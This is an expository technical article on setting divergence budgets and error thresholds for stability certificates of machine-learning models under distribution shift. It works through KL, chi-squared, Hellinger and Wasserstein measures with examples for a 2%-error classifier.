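# Setting Divergence Budgets and Error Thresholds When Certifying Model Stability Under Distribution Shift

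## What a stability certificate says

A stability certificate guarantees that a machine-learning model's average error stays below a stated limit on every data distribution within a stated distance of the one the test data came from. Such certificates are part of the study of distributional robustness, which is how well predictions and decisions hold up when the data change.

Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. A test score measures how well a model performs on cases like those in the test set, and models with similar scores can perform very differently on other cases. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) trained several classifiers on 2015 data from a US health survey to predict whether a person had recently visited a doctor. A gradient-boosted tree model and a random forest had almost the same accuracy on held-out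 cases from 2015. On the surveys from the next three years, the random forest kept its accuracy, while the boosted trees lost much of theirs.

No certificate can cover every shift, because no model can do well on data completely unlike its training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that any claim about performance under shift must therefore restrict both the type of shift and its degree. A certificate does this with a divergence budget, the largest distance from the test distribution that it covers. It also has an error threshold, the highest average error that counts as acceptable. Someone has to choose both numbers, and the same model can pass or fail depending on those choices.

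### The quantities involved

The reference distribution, P, is the distribution the evaluation data came from. Each case in it is an input paired with its correct answer, and the test set is a sample of these cases. A shifted distribution, Q, is another distribution of such cases that the model might encounter in use.

A loss scores a single prediction, with higher numbers for worse predictions. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The expected loss on a distribution is the average loss over all its cases, written E_P[loss] for P and E_Q[loss] for Q. With 0-1 loss, the expected loss is the error rate. The error rate on P is called the nominal error, written as lower-case p.

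A divergence is a number that measures how far Q is from P. The most common choice is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ ln( Q(z) / P(z) ) ]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average, over cases z drawn from Q, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of z's probability under Q to its probability under P. It is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

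Some examples show how a divergence in nats relates to the size of a shift. Suppose Q is P with some cases removed and the rest left in their old proportions. If the remaining cases made up half of P, each becomes twice as common, and the divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats. If they made up a tenth of P, it is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Shifts in practice can be much smaller. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a paper on models that may decline to answer, uses CLINC in its experiments, a benchmark of user requests that includes some the system cannot handle. These out-of-scope requests make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool and 18.18% of the official test mixture. If nothing else differed between the two, the divergence would be about 0.083 nats.

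The order of the two distributions matters, since D(P‖Q) usually differs from D(Q‖P). The KL divergence D(Q‖P) is infinite whenever Q contains cases that could not occur under P, so a finite budget admits only reweightings of what P already contains. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states this restriction explicitly in its treatment of KL neighbourhoods. Such reweightings are subpopulation shifts, in which existing kinds of case become more or less frequent but no new kinds appear. Other measures, such as Wasserstein distances, can be finite even when Q contains new cases, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) presents a certificate with a Wasserstein radius.

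The divergence budget has the symbol ρ and the error threshold the symbol r. With these in place the certificate becomes a short formula. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, write it as an implication:

for every Q: if the distance from P to Q is at most ρ, then E_Q[loss] ≤ C

Here C is a bound computed from the model's behaviour on P. If C is below r, the verdict is "certified". A computed bound may exceed the true worst case, so a C above r does not show that the model fails. Refuting the certificate requires a Q within the budget on which the expected loss reaches r. If there is neither a C below r nor a known Q of this kind, the verdict is "undecided".

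In learning theory, "stability" can also mean how much a trained model changes when one training example changes. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (Katende, 2026) uses "stability certificate" in that sense. A certificate against distribution shift covers a distribution as a whole, not any single input, so a model can pass at a 10% error threshold and still get one particular kind of request wrong every time.

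### Two questions and one verdict

There are two ways to look for the answer. An analyst can fix the budget and ask how bad the expected loss could get within it. The answer is the worst-case risk:

W(ρ) = sup { E_Q[loss] : D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ }

The symbol "sup" stands for the largest value, or the limit of values that come arbitrarily close to it. Alternatively the analyst can fix the threshold and ask how small a shift would be enough to reach it. That answer is the stability value:

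S(r) = inf { D(Q‖P) : E_Q[loss] ≥ r }

where "inf" is the counterpart for the smallest value. The worst-case risk is on the scale of the loss, and the stability value is in nats.

The constraint in one problem is the objective in the other. If the stability value at threshold r is greater than the budget ρ, every distribution on which the model's expected loss reaches r lies further away than ρ, so every distribution inside the budget has an expected loss below r. If the stability value is less than ρ, some distribution inside the budget has an expected loss of at least r, so the worst-case risk is also at least r. Checking whether the worst-case risk is below r therefore gives the same verdict as checking whether the stability value is above ρ, but the first comparison is in units of loss and the second is in units of divergence.

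That argument leaves open what happens exactly at the boundary. Breuer and Csiszár (2013) settle this for a broad class of divergences in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*. They work in finance, so they look for a portfolio's lowest expected profit instead of the highest expected loss, but the mathematics is the same with the sign changed. They consider the smallest divergence that brings the expected profit to a given level. This divergence is a convex function of the level, and it is zero at the portfolio's expected profit under the original distribution. It therefore rises steadily as the level gets worse, and each budget corresponds to exactly one level, which is the worst case for that budget. In the notation used above, W(ρ) = r exactly when S(r) = ρ, so the two functions are inverses.

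This holds up to a maximum budget, beyond which the worst case cannot get worse. For a 0-1 loss, the maximum is −ln p, which is large enough to allow a Q made up only of cases the model gets wrong, with an error rate of 100%.

### A classifier with 2% test error

Suppose a classifier has a nominal error rate of p = 2% and its users can accept up to r = 10%. We treat the 2% as exact for now, although a finite test set would give only an estimate. How far does the data distribution have to move before the error rate reaches 10%?

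Any Q can differ from P in the share of cases that the model gets wrong, which moves from p to some new value q. It can also differ in the mix of cases among the wrong predictions, and in the mix among the right ones. The KL divergence splits exactly along these lines:

D(Q‖P) = kl(q‖p) + q · D_wrong + (1 − q) · D_right

The terms D_wrong and D_right are the divergences between the new and old mixes within each group, and the first term is the binary KL divergence, which depends on two error rates only:

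kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Changing the mix within a group uses up divergence and does nothing to the error rate. In the smallest shift that reaches the threshold both of those terms are therefore zero, and Q differs from P only in making errors more frequent. The binary divergence grows as q moves up from p, so the smallest shift stops at q = r. The stability value is then

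S(r) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.02 and r = 0.10, the sum goes as follows:

| Step | Wrong predictions | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Share under P | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Share under Q | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Ratio, Q to P | 5 | 0.918 |
| Natural logarithm of the ratio | 1.609 | −0.0852 |
| Logarithm times the share under Q | 0.1609 | −0.0766 |

Adding the two entries in the last row gives 0.0843, so the stability value is about 0.084 nats. The model gets about 200 out of 10,000 draws from P wrong. The worst Q makes each of those error cases five times as common and the other cases about 8% less common, so 10,000 draws from Q contain about 1,000 errors.

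This is a special case of a general result that Namkoong and colleagues use. For any loss, the smallest shift that reaches a threshold reweights each case by an exponential function of its loss, which is called exponential tilting. A 0-1 loss takes only two values, so there are only two weights, here 5 and 0.918.

Now the verdict follows for any budget. With ρ = 0.05 nats the classifier passes, because 0.084 is greater than 0.05. With ρ = 0.10 it fails. Solving the same formula in the other direction, for the error rate at which the divergence equals the budget, gives the worst-case risk:

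| Budget ρ, in nats | Worst-case error rate | Verdict at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.3% | certified |
| 0.05 | 7.8% | certified |
| 0.10 | 10.9% | refuted |
| 0.50 | 27.4% | refuted |

A budget of 0.01 nats is enough to more than double the error rate, because errors are rare under P and a small divergence can multiply them. The worst-case error rate reaches 100% at a budget of −ln 0.02, or about 3.9 nats.

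These are worst cases, and a shift of the same size can be nearly harmless. If the shift removes only cases that the model gets right, amounting to about 8% of P, the divergence is also 0.084 nats, but the error rate rises only from 2% to about 2.2%. The divergence measures the size of the shift and not its direction, so the certificate has to cover the most damaging direction.

A stability certificate holds the second argument of the binary divergence, p, fixed and solves for the first. *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes* (2022), which bounds the error of trained models, uses the same divergence but holds the first argument fixed and solves for the second. The two inverses are easy to confuse. With a budget of 0.084 nats, using the wrong one would give a worst-case error rate of about 13.5% instead of the correct 10%.

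The nominal error p is the only property of the model that enters the formula. With 0-1 loss and no restriction beyond the KL budget, the classifier with the lower test error therefore always comes out as more stable. Two classifiers with the same p have the same stability value at every threshold, even if one is more fragile in practice.

The health-survey classifiers show the difference a further restriction can make. Namkoong and colleagues allowed only the distribution of a few variables, such as employment and overnight hospital stays, to shift, and estimated each model's error rate for people with given values of those variables. Their threshold was an error rate of about 44%, roughly three times the test error. The last column below shows the result of applying the plain binary formula, which they did not use for these classifiers, to the same test errors and threshold.

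| Model | Test error | Stability value, selected variables only (nats) | Stability value, binary formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.638 | 0.244 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 | 0.240 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 | 0.234 |

The binary formula narrowly ranks the boosted trees first because they had the lowest test error. The restricted version ranks them last, and they did worst in later years. The evidence is mixed, though, because logistic regression and the random forest performed about equally well in those years despite the wide gap between their stability values. Still, most of what a certificate can reveal about a particular model seems to come from the choice of allowed shifts.

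### Why fix the threshold first

Namkoong and colleagues argue that which of the two questions an analyst asks matters for the person who has to choose the numbers, even if the answers are the same. Engineers and analysts can often use past data and domain knowledge to say how much monetary loss or prediction error they could tolerate, but few could say whether 0.05 or 0.5 nats is a plausible shift. In the paper's words, "humans are typically unable to reason on the scale of distribution shifts", and choosing a magnitude in a principled way is a longstanding open problem.

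A stability value works like sensitivity analysis in studies of cause and effect. Early evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was observational, so some unrecorded factor, such as a hormone, might have explained the link. Without having to guess the factor's actual strength, researchers calculated how strong it would have to be to explain away the finding, and the answer was implausibly strong. Similarly, a stability value gives the size of shift that would make performance unacceptable, and people then judge whether that much shift is likely.

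The threshold is especially simple to choose for classifiers. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) also defines stability as the smallest perturbation that raises the risk to a threshold, and notes that with 0-1 loss this threshold is an acceptable error rate, which a hospital or bank may already have. An acceptable level is harder to name for other losses, such as the logarithmic loss common in training, so some of the advantage disappears.

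A weaker argument for the same conclusion comes from Namkoong and colleagues, who compared three policies for scheduling jobs in a queue and found that the ranking by worst-case cost changed with the budget. But rankings by stability depend on the threshold in the same way. The two functions are inverses, so if the worst-case curves of two policies cross, their stability curves cross as well. The paper's own figures show this. A policy trained by reinforcement learning had an average cost of about 1,869, and a simple index rule had one of about 1,904. At a threshold of 1,880, the learned policy can still tolerate some shift and the index rule can tolerate none, but at the paper's threshold of about 3,721, the index rule is more stable. The point about interpretation is still a good one, and Namkoong and colleagues concede that no class of criteria is better in every case.

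Fixing the threshold first does not remove the need for a budget. Namkoong and colleagues can mostly do without one because they want to compare designs, so they only need to know which has the higher stability value. Certification is a yes-or-no decision about one model, and a stability value of 0.084 nats is not enough to make that decision without specifying how much shift the model has to withstand.

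Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, faced the same problem with a closely related measure. They looked for the smallest shift that would bring a statistical estimate, such as a regression coefficient, to zero, and reported it as exp(−D), where D is the KL divergence of that shift. The result lies between 0 and 1, and values near 1 indicate fragile findings. They expected people to use it for ranking, but acknowledged that some would want a cut-off. They wrote that any cut-off should generally depend on the shift expected between settings, and suggested from experience that values above 0.6 be treated as a sign of instability.

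On that scale the 2% classifier, with its 10% threshold, scores exp(−0.084), or about 0.92, and counts as clearly unstable. A cut-off of 0.6 corresponds to a budget of about 0.51 nats. Within that budget the classifier's error rate could reach 28%, so it would pass only if its users could tolerate a rate that high. The suggestion came from work on statistical estimates, and there is little reason to expect it to suit the error rate of a deployed classifier.

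The advantage of starting from the threshold is that the stability value doesn't depend on the budget, so people can set the budget later. Anyone with an estimate of how much the data might shift can compare it with the stability value of 0.084 nats. Someone who took the CLINC shift of 0.083 nats as typical would certify the classifier with a worst-case error rate of 9.9%, but would have to refuse if the expected shift were even 2% larger.

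## Choosing which shifts to allow and how to measure them

The comparison with CLINC is valid only because both numbers are KL divergences. In another measure, the CLINC shift and the smallest shift that raises the classifier's error to 10% would both have different sizes. An analyst therefore has to decide what kinds of change the certificate should cover, and pick a measure that suits them, before setting a budget.

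A hospital that uses a model to read chest X-rays might begin to admit more elderly patients, or it might buy a scanner that makes every image slightly brighter. Admitting more elderly patients produces more images of a kind the test set already contains. The new scanner produces images that the old one could not have made, although each is very close to an old one. Depending on how the shift is measured, a budget of 0.1 can allow a large rise in elderly patients and rule out even the slightest brightening, or the reverse.

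### Reweighting cases and moving them

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare two distributions case by case. Write t for the ratio Q(z)/P(z), the number of times more common case z is under Q than under P. An f-divergence is the average, over P, of a convex function f of this ratio, with f(1) = 0:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f( Q(z) / P(z) ) ]

For KL, f(t) = t ln t. The formula uses only the ratios, so the similarity between cases doesn't affect the result.

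Like KL, the chi-squared divergence becomes infinite when new cases appear, so the new scanner exceeds every finite budget in either measure, even if it brightens images only slightly. Total variation and Hellinger distance stay finite, but they reach their maximum of 1 whenever P and Q have no cases in common, whether the new images are slightly brighter or pure noise. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) rejects divergences for this reason.

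Namkoong and colleagues argue that the restriction matters little in practice because they consider the distribution of a real-valued loss, which often covers a long continuous range. A brighter image can still produce a loss of a size already seen. With a 0-1 loss, though, the certificate is circular. The error rate determines the whole loss distribution, so assuming that the distribution will move by less than 0.084 nats is the same as assuming that the error rate will stay below 10%.

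Wasserstein distances measure how far cases have to move. Pair up the cases of P with the cases of Q so that all of P turns into all of Q, and take the average distance between partners. The Wasserstein distance is this average under the pairing that makes it smallest:

W₁(P, Q) = inf over pairings of E[ distance(x, x′) ]

If the new scanner brightens every image by two levels out of 255, and the analyst measures distance by average brightness, the Wasserstein distance is 2. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the same shift has a distance of about 0.008. Rescaling the data changes a Wasserstein distance but not an f-divergence, so a Wasserstein budget can't be interpreted without its units.

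The analyst also has to choose how to measure the distance between two individual cases. Kumar and colleagues wanted to cover visible colour changes in photographs, which are very large when measured by summing pixel differences, so they defined the distance between two images as the size of the colour adjustment that turns one into the other. A budget on this distance limits the average adjustment, so some images can change a great deal if others change little.

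### What a value of 0.1 allows

Even among f-divergences the same number can give opposite verdicts. The earlier argument for KL, that the cheapest shift treats all wrong predictions alike and all right predictions alike, works for the whole family. Replacing the ratios within a group by their average leaves the error rate unchanged, and it cannot increase the divergence, because a convex function of an average is never more than the average of the function. The smallest divergence that takes the error rate from p to q is therefore

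d(q, p) = p · f( q/p ) + (1 − p) · f( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

For the chi-squared divergence, take f(t) = (t − 1)². The two terms become (q − p)²/p and (q − p)²/(1 − p), which add up to

d(q, p) = (q − p)² / ( p(1 − p) )

With p = 0.02 and a budget of 0.1, this gives q = 0.02 + √(0.1 × 0.0196), or about 6.4%. For total variation, f(t) = ½|t − 1|. Each of the two terms is half of |q − p|, so the divergence equals the change in the error rate, and the worst case under the same budget is 12%.

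The Hellinger distance H is the square root of an f-divergence with f(t) = 1 − √t. For two outcomes,

H² = 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q))

and H = 0.1 gives a worst-case error rate of 7.8%.

| Measure | Function f(t) | Worst error at a budget of 0.1 | Verdict at r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, in nats | t ln t | 10.9% | refuted |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 6.4% | certified |
| Total variation | ½\|t − 1\| | 12.0% | refuted |
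| Hellinger | 1 − √t, then a square root | 7.8% | certified |

Conventions also differ within a single measure. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) puts a factor of ½ in front of the chi-squared divergence, which raises the worst case at a budget of 0.1 from 6.4% to 8.3%. A KL budget of 0.1 bits instead of nats gives 9.1%. If 0.1 is the squared Hellinger distance, the worst case is 31%. A certificate should include the formula for its divergence, because the name alone doesn't specify the convention.

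These measures can rank two shifts in opposite orders, so they are not just different scales for the same quantity, like miles and kilometres. The table below compares the shift that makes the classifier's errors five times as common with one that removes a tenth of the population and keeps the rest in the same proportions.

| | Errors five times as common | A tenth of the population disappears |
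|---|---|---|
| KL, in nats | 0.084 | 0.105 |
| Chi-squared | 0.327 | 0.111 |
| Total variation | 0.080 | 0.100 |
| Hellinger | 0.127 | 0.227 |
| New error rate | 10% | at most 2.2% |

Three of the measures are larger for the loss of a tenth of the population, though that shift does far less harm even if the model gets every missing case right. The chi-squared divergence is larger for the other shift because it grows quickly when a few cases become many times more common.

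This can mislead an analyst who expects to lose up to a tenth of the population and sets the KL budget at −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats to match. That budget also allows shifts that concentrate on the errors, and the worst of these raises the error rate to 11.2%. A limit on the ratio Q/P would describe the expected change better, and budgets based on the worst subpopulation of a given size set such a limit.

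The choice of divergence matters less for small budgets. Every smooth function f is close to a parabola near t = 1, so the divergences nearly agree once their scales are matched. At a budget of 0.001, the KL divergence allows an error rate of 2.66%, and chi-squared with the factor of ½ allows 2.63%. At larger budgets, the result depends mainly on how f behaves at high ratios, and a function that climbs steeply there allows fewer shifts. Duchi and Namkoong regard the right choice of f and of the budget as an important open question. For now, they suggest splitting the available data into deliberately dissimilar validation sets and choosing an f and a budget that work well across them.

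### Why no f-divergence improves on test accuracy

A more awkward consequence of the formula for d(q, p) is that, with a 0-1 loss and every reweighting within the budget allowed, worst-case error is a monotone function of ordinary error. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved this for any f-divergence and any positive budget in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*. If classifier A's worst-case error is below 100%, it is lower than classifier B's exactly when A's ordinary error is lower than B's. If A's worst-case error is 100%, so is that of every classifier with the same or a higher ordinary error.

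The proof starts from the reduction to two outcomes. The shift that reaches a given error with the least divergence has one ratio for wrong predictions and one for right predictions, so the worst-case error W is the largest q for which d(q, p) ≤ ρ. As with KL, W depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error p, so classifiers with the same ordinary error have the same worst-case error.

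We still need to show that W rises with p. Suppose a second classifier has a higher ordinary error p′, and let q be the first classifier's worst-case error, where q is below 100%.

- If p′ is at least q, the second classifier's worst case is above q. A positive budget always leaves room for some increase over p′, unless p′ is already 100%.
- If p′ lies between p and q, it is a blend of the two, p′ = (1 − λ)p + λq, with λ between 0 and 1. The function d is convex in its second argument and d(q, q) = 0, so d(q, p′) ≤ (1 − λ) · d(q, p) ≤ (1 − λ)ρ. This is less than ρ. The second classifier can therefore reach an error rate of q without using up its budget, and the remainder takes it higher.

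Hu and colleagues give a longer proof of the inequality, in which they interpolate each ratio towards 1, but it uses the same convexity.

So switching from KL to chi-squared changes the worst-case figures but not the ranking of classifiers. The guarantee remains valid, but certifying a classifier at a 10% threshold with a KL budget of 0.05 nats is the same as requiring a test error below about 3.1%. Anyone who uses these certificates to choose between models, or to tune a setting such as regularisation strength, will make the same choice as they would from test accuracy.

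The theorem needs the 0-1 loss. With a graded loss, one model might lose 0.1 on a fifth of the cases and another 1 on a fiftieth. Both have an average loss of 0.02, but reweighting can raise the first model's average to at most 0.1, while it can raise the second's to 1. For classifiers judged by error rate, the remedy is to allow fewer shifts.

### Allowing only some variables to shift

Hu and colleagues trace the problem to allowing each case to be reweighted separately, so that the worst-case shift can concentrate weight on the model's individual errors. They instead divide the data into groups and let only the groups' shares change. The mix of cases within each group stays fixed, so when a group becomes more common, its correct predictions gain weight along with its errors.

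Two classifiers with 2% error now come apart. Suppose A has an error rate of 2% everywhere, while B has 11% in a group that makes up a tenth of the data and 1% in the rest. Under the chi-squared divergence without the factor of ½, and for budgets small enough that no group's share falls to zero, Hu and colleagues give the worst-case error as

W = p + √ρ × (standard deviation of the error rate across groups)

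The standard deviation is zero for A and 3 percentage points for B. With ρ = 0.1, the worst cases are 2% for A and 2.9% for B, compared with 6.4% for both under the unrestricted budget.

The restriction also changes whether a classifier passes. Classifier B reaches an error rate of 10% only if the difficult group grows from 10% to 90% of the data. That takes 1.76 nats of KL divergence, compared with 0.084 nats without the restriction. With a KL budget of 0.10 nats, B's worst-case error is 3.6%, so it passes the test that the 2% classifier failed without the restriction. Classifier A can never reach 10%, so its stability value is infinite.

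That infinity is suspect because A could be wrong on 40% of an unnamed subgroup that makes up 5% of each group, and right everywhere else. If that subgroup grew to a quarter of the data, A's error rate would be 10%. The certificate doesn't cover this shift because nobody listed the subgroup among the things that could change.

Experiments by Hu and colleagues confirm that the restricted measure can rank models differently from accuracy. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets, with 50 random training/test splits and a KL budget of 0.5, and let only the class shares shift. On Adult, a set of census records, ordinary training gave a test error of 15.3% and a worst-case error of 30.4%. Training against shifts in the class shares raised the test error to 18.7% but lowered the worst-case error to 19.1%. Training against unrestricted reweighting had almost no effect, with errors of 15.4%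 and 30.4%. On the satimage dataset, however, training against class shifts raised the test error from 25.2% to 32.2% and left the worst-case error unchanged.

Groups are natural when an analyst expects a change in the mix of classes, sites or periods. When several variables may shift together, the same idea works with the conditional risk, which is the expected loss among cases that share given values of the chosen variables Z:

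R(Z) = E[ loss | Z ]

The certificate covers changes in the distribution of Z, assuming that the distribution of everything else given Z stays fixed. Since R(Z) is an average over many cases, it usually lies strictly between 0 and 1, so Hu and colleagues' theorem no longer applies.

This is how Namkoong and colleagues restricted the shifts for the health-survey classifiers, which predicted doctor visits by low-income people from 396 variables. For Z they chose nine of these:

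- sex, years of education and Medicaid enrolment
- weekly working hours, whether the person was looking for work, and whether the person had retired
- whether the person was in excellent health, the number of overnight hospital stays, and the number of recent home visits by health professionals

They trained each classifier on 80% of the 2015 records and calibrated its probabilities on another 10%. On a further 5% they trained a random forest to predict, from Z alone, how likely the classifier was to be wrong. They used the forest's predictions on the last 5% as estimates of R(Z) and computed the stability value from them.

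The boosted trees had the lowest stability value at the 44% threshold, and they stayed last when Namkoong and colleagues varied the threshold from 28% to 50%. Their poor results in later years seem to come partly from relying too heavily on the number of home visits, which changed considerably over time.

The method succeeded here partly because home visits were among the nine variables in Z. An analyst who had left them out might well have missed the weakness. The random forest, trained on a twentieth of the data, is another weak point in the method. If it smoothed over real differences between groups of people, it made R(Z) too flat and the stability values too high.

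Adding variables to Z can only lower the stability value or leave it unchanged. With no variables, R(Z) equals the nominal error everywhere and the stability value is infinite. With enough variables to determine whether each prediction is right, R(Z) is always 0 or 1, and the stability value reduces to the binary formula, which ranks models by accuracy. Stability values for different choices of Z are therefore not comparable, and choosing few or irrelevant variables is an easy way to make a model look stable.

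### When a small movement is harmless

Restricting a reweighting doesn't help with the new scanner, which needs a measure that allows cases to move, such as Wasserstein distance. But a small Wasserstein distance doesn't guarantee a small change in error, and *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* gives a counterexample. Under P, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct answer is always 0, and the model always answers 0, so its error rate is zero. Under Q, the inputs have moved by at most some tiny distance, but the correct answer is now always 1, so the error rate is 100%.

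This Wasserstein distance measures only changes in the inputs, so the correct labels can change without increasing it, and the error rate could reach 100% even if the inputs stayed the same.

The model's sensitivity matters too. Suppose the correct label is 0 for every input, and the model outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others. Under P, every input is −0.001, and the model is always right. If every input shifts to 0.001, a Wasserstein distance of 0.002, the model is always wrong, although no label has changed.

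If the 2% classifier is right on 8% of cases that lie within 0.01 units of a point where its answer becomes wrong, an average movement of 0.0008 units across all cases is enough to raise its error rate to 10%. Test error doesn't measure how many cases lie this close, so a Wasserstein certificate can distinguish between two classifiers with equal accuracy.

The usual certificate excludes such jumps by assuming a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much the loss can change per unit of distance. The expected loss under Q is then at most the expected loss under P plus L × ρ. The 0-1 loss has no finite L because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Smoother losses have one, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it becomes extremely large for deep networks, which makes the bound useless.

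They avoid this problem by adding random noise to each input before the model sees it. For any model, the chance of an error then changes gradually as the input moves. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a Wasserstein shift of 0.1σ changes the error rate by at most about 4 percentage points. A classifier that still has 2% error with the noise added would therefore stay below the 10% threshold.

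*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* derives a bound of the L × ρ kind by assuming covariate shift, meaning that the probability of each answer given the input stays the same. This assumption about labels is too weak to support the bound. Suppose the correct answer is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others, and the model always answers 0. If every input moves from −0.001 to 0.001, the rule that links inputs to answers stays the same, and the bound allows no increase in error because the model's output does not depend on its input. Yet the error rate goes from zero to 100%.

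The bound holds if each case keeps its label as it moves. Kumar and colleagues ensure this by making the distance between cases with different labels infinite. Keeping the label fixed is reasonable when an X-ray becomes brighter, since the patient's diagnosis does not depend on the scanner. It is less convincing when a blood-pressure reading moves because the patient has changed, since the correct answer might change too. The infinite distance also means that no finite budget covers a disease becoming more common, because some of the probability has to move from one label to another.

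### Combining the two

A hospital can get a new scanner and more elderly patients in the same year. Blanchet and colleagues cover both by letting each case move to a new input and also take on a new weight w, with the weights averaging 1. A case that moves from x to x′ and ends with weight w has the cost

cost = θ₁ · w · ‖x − x′‖² + θ₂ · φ(w)

The label again stays fixed because changing it has infinite cost. With φ(w) = w ln w − w + 1, the average of φ(w) over the data is the KL divergence. The stability value is the smallest average cost at which the w-weighted expected loss reaches the threshold.

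The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ set the penalties for moving cases and for changing their weights, respectively. If θ₁ is infinite, only the weights can change, and the measure reduces to the one Namkoong and colleagues used. An infinite θ₂ fixes the weights, so cases can only move. Blanchet and colleagues call the movement of inputs "data corruption", which includes measurement error and deliberate manipulation. In their experiments they kept 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ equal to 5, so lowering one penalty raised the other.

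An example with 200 points in two classes and a logistic regression model illustrates the difference. The worst shift was the change with the lowest total penalty that raised the model's average logarithmic loss from 0.1 to 0.5. When only weights could change, this shift concentrated weight on a few points near the boundary. When only inputs could change, it moved many points a long way. With both penalties set to 0.4, it moved points moderately and spread the weight more evenly.

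Their main comparison used census data from California, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained a small neural network in three ways:

- ordinary training, which minimises the average loss
- adversarial training, which minimises the loss after shifting each input in the most harmful direction, with a penalty for distance
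- tilted training, which gives extra weight to cases with high loss

Adversarial training and tilted training both produced markedly more stable models than ordinary training. Adversarial training looked more stable when the penalty on data corruption was low, and tilted training looked more stable when the penalty on reweighting was low. The same pattern appeared in data on public health insurance and on COVID-19 deaths in Brazil. Which model counts as most stable therefore depends on the penalties, and an analyst who sets them has to say how much movement in the inputs is as likely, or as worrying, as a given change in the mix of cases.

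The result is weaker evidence than it may seem that the measure predicts behaviour in use. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the same movement cost that the stability measure uses, and tilted training minimises the same exponential average that appears in the formula for KL stability, so each method was almost certain to do well on its matching measure. Blanchet and colleagues also set an extreme threshold, a logarithmic loss of 3.0, whereas a model that gave every person a 50% chance of earning more than $50,000 would have a loss of only 0.69. The comparison did not include data from a later year or another state, whereas the health-survey study included later surveys.

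They also let only one input variable move at a time, which corresponds to choosing Z for a reweighting. With an error threshold of 40%, both the neural network and a logistic regression model were notably sensitive to the variable that marks a person as American Indian. The network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group on which it did worst. Adversarial training that perturbed only this variable improved the worst group's accuracy more than training that perturbed all the racial variables.

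## Setting the error threshold

The right error threshold depends on what people use the predictions for, the consequences of a mistake, and what people would do without the model. Blanchet and colleagues tested income models at a 40% threshold, but those models are wrong about only 17 to 18% of people on ordinary data. An error rate of 25% might already be too high for someone who relies on the predictions, while someone doing a rough first sort might accept 40%.

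### Choosing the loss

The threshold has the same units as the loss, so the analyst has to choose the loss first. People can usually name an acceptable error rate, but many classifiers train on cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss mentioned earlier, which is the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer).

A cross-entropy of 0.5 is a poor guide to how often a model is wrong. If a model choosing between two answers always gives the correct one a probability of 61%, it has a cross-entropy of about 0.5 and makes no errors. A model that is almost certain of the correct answer in 95% of cases, but gives it a probability of only 1 in 22,000 in the rest, also has a cross-entropy of about 0.5, but its error rate is 5%.

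Cross-entropy also changes with the model's confidence, even if every answer stays the same. Suppose the 2% classifier chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability:

| Probability given to the chosen answer | Error rate | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 0.149 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.102 |
| 99.99% | 2% | 0.184 |

A limit of 0.12 would accept the middle version and reject the other two, although all three give identical answers. For the same reason, cross-entropy can rise during training while the error rate stays constant.

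Cross-entropy sets an upper limit on the error rate. A wrong prediction gives the correct answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. The error rate is therefore at most the cross-entropy divided by 0.693, and a cross-entropy below 0.069 guarantees an error rate below 10%. All three versions in the table exceed 0.069 before any shift. A cross-entropy of 0.5 guarantees only that the error rate is at most 72%, and at 3.0 the limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

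An error rate is a poor choice when people act on the probabilities themselves, as an insurer does when setting a price. In that case, the monetary cost of acting on each prediction is usually a better loss than cross-entropy, because people can judge whether an amount of money is acceptable.

### Absolute and relative limits

An analyst can set a limit on the error rate as an absolute figure, a margin over the model's test error, or a multiple of that test error. For the 2% classifier, an absolute limit of 10%, a margin of 8 percentage points and a factor of five all give a limit of 10%. For a second classifier with a test error of 4%, they give limits of 10%, 12% and 20%, respectively. The stability values below come from the binary KL formula.

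| Form of the limit | Threshold and stability value, 2% classifier | Threshold and stability value, 4% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of 10% | 10%, 0.084 nats | 10%, 0.034 nats |
| Test error plus 8 points | 10%, 0.084 nats | 12%, 0.055 nats |
| Five times the test error | 10%, 0.084 nats | 20%, 0.176 nats |

With a budget of 0.10 nats, the factor of five certifies the worse classifier and rejects the better one. The margin gives less perverse results, but with a budget of 0.05 nats it certifies the second classifier, whose worst-case error rate is 11.5%. Both rules give a weaker model a higher limit because the limit rises with the model's initial error rate.

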